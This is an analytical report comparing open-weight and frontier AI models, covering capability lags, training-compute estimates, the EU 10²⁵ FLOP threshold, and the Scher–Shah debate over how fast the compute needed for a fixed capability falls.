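METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it is expected to succeed on about half of tasks that take people that long. Its chances vary from task to task, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A follower with the same horizon could therefore succeed on quite different tasks.

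In a preliminary evaluation of six DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about level with frontier models from late 2024, a lag of five to nine months depending on the exact months compared. On the ECI, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores slightly below o1, which was just under six months older. So DeepSeek's models don't seem to have lagged much more on METR's tasks than on benchmarks in general.

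As of May 2026, METR's update list had no open-weight model added after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The list also includes DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models and gpt-oss-120b. METR warns that its time-horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. It could still determine when an open-weight model matched an older closed model with a shorter horizon, but it couldn't reliably measure how far ahead the leading models are.

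### Furniture, office work and programming

Most of the long tests cover hacking and software, so there is less evidence from other fields. Epoch AI tested visual and spatial reasoning, rather than long tasks, by using 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds to see how well models reason about assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

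With so few photos, the seven-month figure is uncertain. If the photos count as 60 independent questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The frontier rose by 5.2 points a month on average, so that error alone equals more than a month of progress. Photos from the same build probably resemble one another, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

Epoch AI also gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks from its own work, such as making graphics, building interactive data tools and designing research. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. The test doesn't give a lag in months, because Epoch AI didn't identify an earlier closed model that performed at the same level.

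Programming is a counterexample. According to the business news site KrASIA, GLM-5.3 ranked second behind Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, which tests models on difficult software engineering projects. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after Fable 5.

A model can nearly match a frontier model on one test of a skill and trail it on another. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.8 on the tool-use test MCP-Atlas, but it was far behind on Tool-Decathlon, another tool-use test. It also trailed Opus 4.8 by about ten points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, so even short questions can show a gap if they are hard enough.

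### Whether long tasks add to the lag

The table compares each follower's lag, in months, on hacking tasks, multi-step tasks and general scales. Each lag is measured up to the follower's release.

| Follower | Short hacking tasks | Work of many steps | General scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, mid-2025 | no figure | 5 to 9 (METR) | just under 6 (ECI) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 5 (AISI) | over 7 (AISI) | 8 (CAISI) |
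| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 (AISI) | just under 7 (AISI) | 6 (CAISI), almost 7 (ECI) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | no figure | under 8 (UK AISI and CAISI) | 4.4 (ECI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | no figure | 4 (AISI) | no figure |

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lag the frontier by longer on the 32-step network than on short hacking tasks, but by about as long as on general scales. Both models were closer to the frontier on the short hacking tasks than in most other work, so the table doesn't support a rule that long tasks add months to an open-weight model's general lag.

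Nearly all the dated matches put the lag between four and nine months, whether in hacking, software or furniture assembly. The measurements conflict on whether the lag is longer on long tasks. AISI's July study is the only one that tested the same followers on short and long tasks in one field, and it found a difference of two to three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's four-month lag could mean that this difference has since disappeared, or that the model is even closer to the frontier on short tasks. We can't tell which unless AISI publishes its short-task results for the model.

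## Estimating how much less compute the matching model used

Once a match has held up, the compute ratio is the frontier model's training compute divided by the matching model's. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the model's size and the amount of text they trained it on, which is enough to calculate the compute. Developers of closed models seldom publish either, so the frontier model's compute is often an outsider's guess.

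### Counting the operations

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, explains where the six comes from. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. The formula leaves out the work that grows with the length of text a model reads at once, so it is somewhat low for training on long documents.

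Most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these, N is the number of active parameters, the ones that process a given token. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, the model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That makes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

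the same figure as in Epoch AI's database. Anyone who used the total number of parameters would get 9.3 × 10²⁵, 31 times too much, and would conclude that Kimi K2 took more compute than GPT-4.

### Multiplying chips, time and utilisation

If the number of parameters or tokens is unknown, the hardware may still give an answer:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips fall well short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

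Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI reported took about 2,500 days of computing on a single V100 chip. A V100 can do at most 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. When it can use both methods, it prefers to count operations, because utilisation is usually an assumption. It puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, but in a comparison of research and training budgets it assumed only 15–35% for the main training on text and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Estimates for the same chips running for the same time can therefore differ by a factor of three, depending on the utilisation assumed.

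With closed models, the number of chips and the training time are uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI assumed that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It estimated the number of chips partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Assuming 30–50% utilisation, combining the lowest values gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and combining the highest gives 7 × 10²⁶. The true values are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and Epoch AI's database lists an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

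### How speculative the figures for closed models are

Even the hardware is often unknown. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from the compute of a smaller Claude model and assumed that Anthropic had scaled it up. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4 relies largely on the company's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute.

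Epoch AI labels each record to show how accurate its estimate is likely to be. With 90% probability, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "Confident" records, 10 for "Likely" records and about 30 for "Speculative" records. Some developers disclose only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points, according to Epoch AI's *AI Models*.

The labels are rough. Each describes the most uncertain of three numbers (compute, parameters and amount of training data), so the compute may be better known than the label implies. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is labelled only "Likely", although the compute estimate based on its cost has a range of a factor of 3 either way. GPT-4 is also labelled "Likely" in the data, but the documentation gives it as an example of a speculative estimate, based on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time.

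A compute ratio would be meaningless if the closed model's compute had been inferred from its benchmark scores, as Epoch AI may do when it knows almost nothing about a model's training. Epoch AI plots the scores of models with known compute, fits a curve and reads off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's scores. Suppose a score of 60 corresponds to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the curve, and a closed model scores 60. If an open-weight model later gets the same score with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the ratio is 5. But that ratio only compares the open-weight model with the curve, and would still be 5 if the closed model had used ten times as much compute. Epoch AI therefore tells users to leave such estimates out of any comparison between compute and benchmarks.

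### Seven matched pairs

The next table lists models from the data that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 lag estimate, because mixing versions of the ECI would make the matches unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5 in these data but 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and that half-point is larger than the difference between the scores of some paired models.

| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Training compute (FLOP) | Label |
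|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | 121.8 (119.1–125.7) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 119.5 (116.3–122.4) | 4.3 × 10²³ | Confident |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.5 (119.2–126.4) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 (126.5–133.6) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Confident |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.4 (124.9–133.2) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
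| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142.0 (139.5–148.5) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.7 (135.1–142.7) | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3, March version | March 2025 | 137.2 (134.7–142.6) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 142.2 (139.2–148.2) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
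| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

The second table pairs them. Its last column gives a 90% range for the ratio, calculated from the labels on the assumption that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Independent errors partly cancel, so uncertainties of a factor of 10 and a factor of 3 combine to a factor of about 13 rather than 30.

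| Earlier model | Later model | Months between | Compute ratio | Range from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June version | Gemma 2 9B | 12 | 49 | 4 to 630 |
| GPT-4, June version | Gemma 2 27B | 12 | 10 | 0.8 to 130 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B | 2 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 3 | 8 | 0.6 to 110 |
| GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3, March version | under 1 | 115 | 9 to 1,500 |
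| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | under 7 | 86 | 1.4 to 5,400 |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 6 | 11 | 0.2 to 710 |

A ratio below 1 would mean that the later model used more compute than the earlier one. Based on the labels alone, the ratio could be below 1 for three of the seven pairs. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the narrower range based on its cost puts the ratio between about 2 and 40.

The match between Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B has the best data, because both developers published the inputs to the formula. It is also one of the closest, with central scores less than half a point apart. Its compute ratio is the smallest in the table, but Alibaba released its model only two months after Meta's. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, five months after Llama, and scored four points higher with a twelfth of Llama's compute.

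The ratio is sensitive to how strictly one defines a match, and a looser definition can make catch-up look quicker as well as less compute-intensive. Google released both Gemma models on the same day. The larger one passed the June version of GPT-4 on central scores with a tenth of the compute. The smaller one scored 2.3 points below it, but the intervals overlap, and counting that as a match gives a ratio of 49. Similarly, allowing a one-point shortfall would make DeepSeek-V3.2 the first match for Grok 4 instead of Kimi K2.5. This would raise the ratio from 86 to 119 and shorten the wait from almost seven months to five.

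Kimi K2.5 scores 1.8 points below GPT-5. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI's May data don't include its training compute. If Kimi K2.6 took at least as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 used at most 11 times as much as Kimi K2.6, based on the central estimates.

### The choice of reference model

The ratios of 86 and 115 come from comparisons with two earlier models, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, that used unusually large amounts of compute for their scores. A model trained with little compute can look extremely efficient next to one that used far more than it needed, so it matters whether some other model had reached the same level sooner.

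OpenAI's o3 came out twelve weeks before Grok 4 and scored 147.3, within 0.2 points of it. Kimi K2.5 followed Grok 4 by under seven months, but it followed o3 by more than nine. Epoch AI has no compute figure for o3. If o3 used as much as the speculative estimate for o1, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the ratio of the earlier model's compute to Kimi K2.5's would fall from 86 to 7.

Other evidence suggests that Grok 4 is a poor baseline. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. The ratio of 86 therefore probably reflects xAI's training methods in 2025 more than progress in the months that followed.

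Using o1 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reference model changes the lag more than the compute ratio. o1 scored 142.8 ten weeks before Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0. The May version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 142.2, came three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of its compute, and more than five months after o1 with about a tenth of its compute.

GPT-4.5 has no catch-up time to measure because the original DeepSeek-R1, which used about a hundredth of the compute, came out five weeks earlier and scored 139.9, two points higher. R1 also narrowly outscored Grok 3, which xAI announced four weeks after R1's release and trained with 100 times as much compute.

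Part of that reduction in compute comes from comparing different kinds of model, since R1 reasons at length before answering and GPT-4.5 doesn't. The two models in the table are more alike because neither is a reasoning model. But DeepSeek had already released the original V3 in December 2024, and Epoch AI gives the same compute figure for the March update. Most of the 115-fold difference therefore existed before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. It reflects two different ways of training at about the same time, rather than progress during the 25 days between the releases in the table.

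The raw ratio also overstates the gap in useful compute between such models. A commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimated that GPT-4.5 took 100 to 200 times as much compute as Kimi K2 or the May version of DeepSeek-R1. The commenter thinks those two get about twice as much from each operation because they send each token through a much smaller share of their parameters than GPT-4.5 plausibly does. They may have lost some of that gain by training on more text than is efficient for their size. After both adjustments, the commenter put GPT-4.5's advantage at 70 to 140 times.

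The estimated saving can depend heavily on which frontier model is used for comparison, even when the candidates come from the same company. GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-4.5, scored 12 points higher with about a sixth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* attributes this to a shift in effort towards the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 used 1/66 as much compute as GPT-4.5 but 1/11 as much as GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is the more capable of the two OpenAI models.

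The fairest comparison would be with the model that had reached the same level with the least compute before the follower came out. For recent levels, nobody outside the laboratories can identify that model, because the most likely candidates, such as o3, have no published compute figures. The pairs in the table least affected by a loose match or a leader that used compute inefficiently have ratios between about 5 and 11.

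### Which pairs straddle the European threshold

On the central estimates, all six earlier models in the pairs are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and all six later ones are below it, but the labelled ranges make this split much less certain. Kimi K2.5, Qwen2.5-72B and, just barely, the May version of DeepSeek-R1 could be above the threshold, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 could be below it. GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are the only pair in which neither model's range crosses the threshold.

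The time that a model below the threshold needed to pass GPT-4 is also shorter in the May data. Qwen2.5-72B passed the first version of GPT-4 in September 2024, 18 months after that version's release and three months before DeepSeek-V3. Meta's Llama 3-70B passed the June 2023 version after ten months. That version scores four points lower than the first, although the data list the same training compute for both.

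A threshold could instead move with the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148, but that the number within a factor of 10 of the largest training run will stay fairly steady at 14 to 16. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, and a threshold at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would cover GPT-5 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any of the models in the table that caught up.

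### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The compute ratio is hardest to estimate for the newest matches because Epoch AI's May data include no training compute figures for the closed models Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

The compute of the open-weight models is easier to estimate. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K2 has. The number of training tokens is unconfirmed, so the formula gives only a range. Training Kimi K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as many as Kimi K2 used, would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model on 28.5 trillion tokens, and the same number would bring Kimi K3 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3 would cross the EU threshold at about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Kimi K2 used.

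Kimi K3 passed GPT-5.2 Pro on the ECI. If GPT-5.2 Pro took about as much compute as GPT-5, which is a guess, it took between 4 and 7 times as much as Kimi K3. By comparison, GPT-5 took 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. On these figures, Kimi K3 took two to three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot caught up partly by using more of it.

Moonshot also reports that Kimi K3's design and training methods made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as with Kimi K2, meaning that the company gets more capability from the same amount of compute. Dividing Kimi K3's FLOP figure by 2.5 would be a mistake, because the compute ratio counts only the operations performed.

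GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. The family has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Training such a model on GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens would take 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more if Z.ai trained the later versions on additional text. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.4 took as much compute as GPT-5, it used about 10 times as much as GLM-5.3. The ratio would be several times larger if OpenAI had returned to training runs of GPT-4.5's size.

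Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, and labels the estimate "Likely". According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the model has 49 billion active parameters, so the estimate corresponds to about 33 trillion training tokens. CAISI found that the model matched GPT-5 after eight months. GPT-5's estimated training compute is about 7 times that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and this ratio is at least as uncertain as the GPT-5 estimate.

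The largest closed models may have used far more compute than this. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* multiplied chips, time and utilisation to estimate 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a three-month run at 40% utilisation, and thought Mythos was plausibly one of the first models large enough to make full use of 10²⁷. Dividing that by Kimi K3's compute would give a ratio of more than 50, but Kimi K3 scores below Mythos Preview, so this would repeat the mistake of comparing Cedar with Birch. Kimi K3.1 Pro did match Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, but calculating a ratio for that pair would require firmer compute figures for both models.

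### Models that fit on one gaming card

Epoch AI's August 2025 study found small models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It looked at models that can run on a single top-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The largest have about 33 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model that size takes up 66 gigabytes, twice the card's memory, so users have to run a compressed version, which may perform slightly worse.

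Epoch AI compared the best small models with the frontier on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index and the Arena. In July 2025, Alibaba released an updated Qwen3-30B-A3B that scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than o1 had scored eight months earlier. It also passed the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Arena after nine months. No small model in the study had quite reached o1 on GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

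A compute ratio measures a saving only if the two models match in capability, and one pair from the study matches on only one of the four measures. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 49 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2025, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 47 in February. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixtieth of Claude's compute. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 17 percentage points ahead on GPQA Diamond, 10 points ahead on MMLU-Pro and 55 rating points ahead on the Arena.

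Small models also tend to fall further behind larger ones on some abilities than on others. *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. A composite score that includes few such tasks will understate the gap.

Chaojun Xiao and colleagues made a much stronger claim about size in 2024, which they called the "densing law". They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to match its benchmark performance. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubled roughly every three and a half months. If that continued, the number of parameters needed for a given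 score would halve in the same time.

The doubling time depends on benchmark scores, so tuning models for benchmarks would make it look shorter. It also describes parameters rather than training compute. If a developer halves the number of parameters and doubles the number of training tokens, the density may double while the estimated training compute, 6 × N × D, stays the same.

### Small models that are expensive to train

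Developers often make that trade on purpose, because a smaller model costs less every time someone uses it, while they pay for the extra training only once. The table compares total size with training compute, using Epoch AI's estimates except for GLM-5, whose figure comes from the formula.

| Model | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
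| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen2.5-32B fits on one gaming card in compressed form, but training it took slightly more compute than training Kimi K2, which has 30 times as many parameters. This is because Qwen2.5-32B uses all of its parameters for every token, while Kimi K2 uses about 3% of its own. Qwen2.5-32B also took slightly more compute to train than DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

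With more text, the difference grows. A model with 32 billion parameters, all of them active, that trains on 36 trillion tokens takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. At 53 trillion tokens, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and still run on the same gaming card.

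## Calculating how fast the compute needed for a fixed level falls

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the least training compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. A measurement of it should start from the model known to have reached that capability with the least compute. One matched pair can't show the usual rate. Qwen2.5-72B matched Llama 3.1 405B two months later with a fifth of the compute, and a fivefold fall every two months would compound to a factor of 5⁶, or more than 15,000, in a year. That figure is absurdly high because Llama 3.1 405B may have used far more compute than its capability required.

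### Converting a rate into a lag

If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it falls by rᵗ in t years. Setting rᵗ equal to the compute ratio R and solving for t gives

lag in years = log(R) / log(r).

The table applies the formula to three compute ratios and gives the lag in months.

| Compute ratio | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
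| 5 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 50 | 31 | 20 | 13 |

The time needed for a tenfold reduction in compute depends on the logarithm of the rate, so an error in a slow rate changes that time much more than the same proportional error in a fast one. Doubling the rate from 3 to 6 shortens the time by about ten months, while doubling it from 30 to 60 shortens it by less than a month and a half, to just under seven months.

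### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Calculating the catch-up rate requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. Efficiency progress at the frontier, meaning the leaders' own gain from better methods, is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone used with it at the time. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers train small models of several sizes with the old method and extrapolate.

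Distillation can make the two rates diverge. Suppose the best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a second model trained on its answers matches it with 10²⁴. The minimum compute needed for that level has fallen tenfold. But as Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), distillation doesn't let a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP reach a higher level, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

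*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that the minimum compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell rapidly. But the best models' training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, and the share of their performance explained by scaling rose from 77% to 88%. Models trained with less compute can therefore catch up quickly even when the frontier advances mainly through larger training runs.

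### MIRI's calculation for 2023 to 2025

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most direct attempt to measure the catch-up rate. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates labelled "Confident" or "Likely" with scores from the Artificial Analysis index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time.

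The calculation takes every model that reached a threshold, such as 20 points on the index, and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model that reached it. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of their training compute against release date gives the rate of decline. At 20 points, the line falls by 0.93 powers of ten a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 8.6 each year.

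Scher repeated this at intervals of five points. Only one model had set a record at 65 points, so that threshold has no slope.

| Threshold | Models that reached it | Record-setters | Period | Yearly fall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 15.7× | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 10.9× | 8 |
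| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 16.6× | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 25.9× | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5× | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11.3× | 0 |
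| 60 | 3 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7× | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judgement. They favour higher capability levels, partly because those matter more and partly because developers now rarely build or test very weak models, which leaves gaps in the data at low levels. The weighted mean of the slopes is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×. The median of the twelve slopes is 16× a year.

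Two thresholds account for most of the gap between the weighted average of 57× and the median of 16×. Without the 45-point threshold, the weighted average drops to about 25×, and without the 25-point threshold as well, it drops to about 17×. The line at 45 points covers less than seven months and begins with Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. The fitted fall over those months is roughly 300-fold, which extrapolates to 30,000-fold over a full year. The median is the better summary because one such line can't move it far.

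Gaps in the data also affect the lowest thresholds. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but it has no compute estimate. The line at 5 points therefore starts from a model that scored far higher, which makes the fall in compute look steeper.

Errors in the compute estimates also make the fall look faster, because the method picks out the lowest figures. If ten models all used the same compute, and each estimate had a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true figure, the lowest estimate would typically be about a third of the true figure. As more models come out, the lowest estimate can fall even if training doesn't improve. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for a few models, including Aya Expanse 8B. Scher then corrected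 those figures.

### Two checks on the result

As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models that were both close to the lowest compute for their level. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including an allowance of 10% for training after the main run. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher. At 57× a year, an elevenfold saving should take

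log(11) / log(57) × 12 ≈ 7.1 months,

so the pair fits the trend. On its own it implies about 47× a year.

The saving was in training, though. The newer model needs more computation to answer because it reasons at length, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher puts the cost of running the tests at about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older. The two base models, without the training that turns them into assistants or reasoners, were very close in capability. This is evidence of a large saving even without long reasoning, but it doesn't show how well the pair represents models from other developers.

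The other check tests whether the result depends on any single model. Scher removed one record-setter at a time, worked out the new list of records and fitted the line again. At eight of the nine weighted thresholds, the rate stayed at 7.8× or more whichever model was removed. At the 10-point threshold, which has only three record-setters, the rate fell as low as 1.2×.

The upper ends were much less stable. At 40 points, removing one particular model raised the rate from 16.5× to almost 17,000×. The test therefore supports a rate well above 3× for these data more strongly than any specific number. It also can't detect a bias that affects most of the later models at once, such as tuning for benchmarks.

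Scher's own estimate, after weighing this result against earlier research, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on the Rosetta Stone paper with Ho and colleagues, objected that the results depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think both were trained with huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

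When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the mean had fallen a lot for the removal of what was probably one influential model, and so preferred the median.

Scher conceded a related weakness, which is that the data omit closed models without a usable compute estimate. One of these, o1, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the line at 45 points should not start with Grok 3, and its slope is too steep. Shah agreed that the missing models were a problem but expected them to make the estimated rate too low in most cases.

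Shah also argued that the method is unreliable because its results vary so widely. Individual thresholds give anything from 1.2× to more than 10¹⁶× a year, depending on which compute estimates one accepts. The largest figures appear only when the data include speculative estimates, such as the one for Grok 4. Scher replied that the spread rules out confidence in a particular number, but that most of the results are still above Scher's previous estimate of 3× a year. Shah agreed with this narrower claim.

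Shah argued that developers tune later models more heavily to benchmarks and that benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations. Neither quantified these effects, but the relation between compute and capability in Ho and colleagues' paper allows a rough estimate. They find that multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raises capability by 0.168 units on their scale, which is almost exactly 4 points on the current ECI.

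A model whose score is inflated by 4 points, the amount assumed earlier when correcting a lag, therefore appears to have used 2.7 times as much training compute as it did. If this inflation grew by 4 points over a year, a true catch-up rate of 3.7× would appear as 10×. The factor of 2.7 would range from 2.3 to 4.1 across the relations between score and compute that Ho and colleagues found in single model families.

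Scher and Shah still disagreed about reasoning models. Scher regarded reasoning as progress like any other, comparable to the arrival of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Shah worried that training compute is no longer a good guide to the cost of getting a result when a model uses a lot of compute on each answer. Scher thought this mattered little for dangerous uses because running costs were small, and cited a paper in which language models developed working exploits for about $24 each. Shah thought running costs did matter for the hardest tasks that are worth paying for.

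This dispute is about what the rate should measure, so more data on training runs wouldn't settle it. Working out who can train a model requires only the training figure, but working out what it costs to do a task requires both figures. Shah concluded that 3× was too low for catch-up but that Scher's method probably gave too high a figure.

### Two forecasts that can't be scored

In December 2025, both predicted the smallest amount of training compute with which any model would score 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had scored 65.9 a year before that date with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

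| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× (4× to 63×) |

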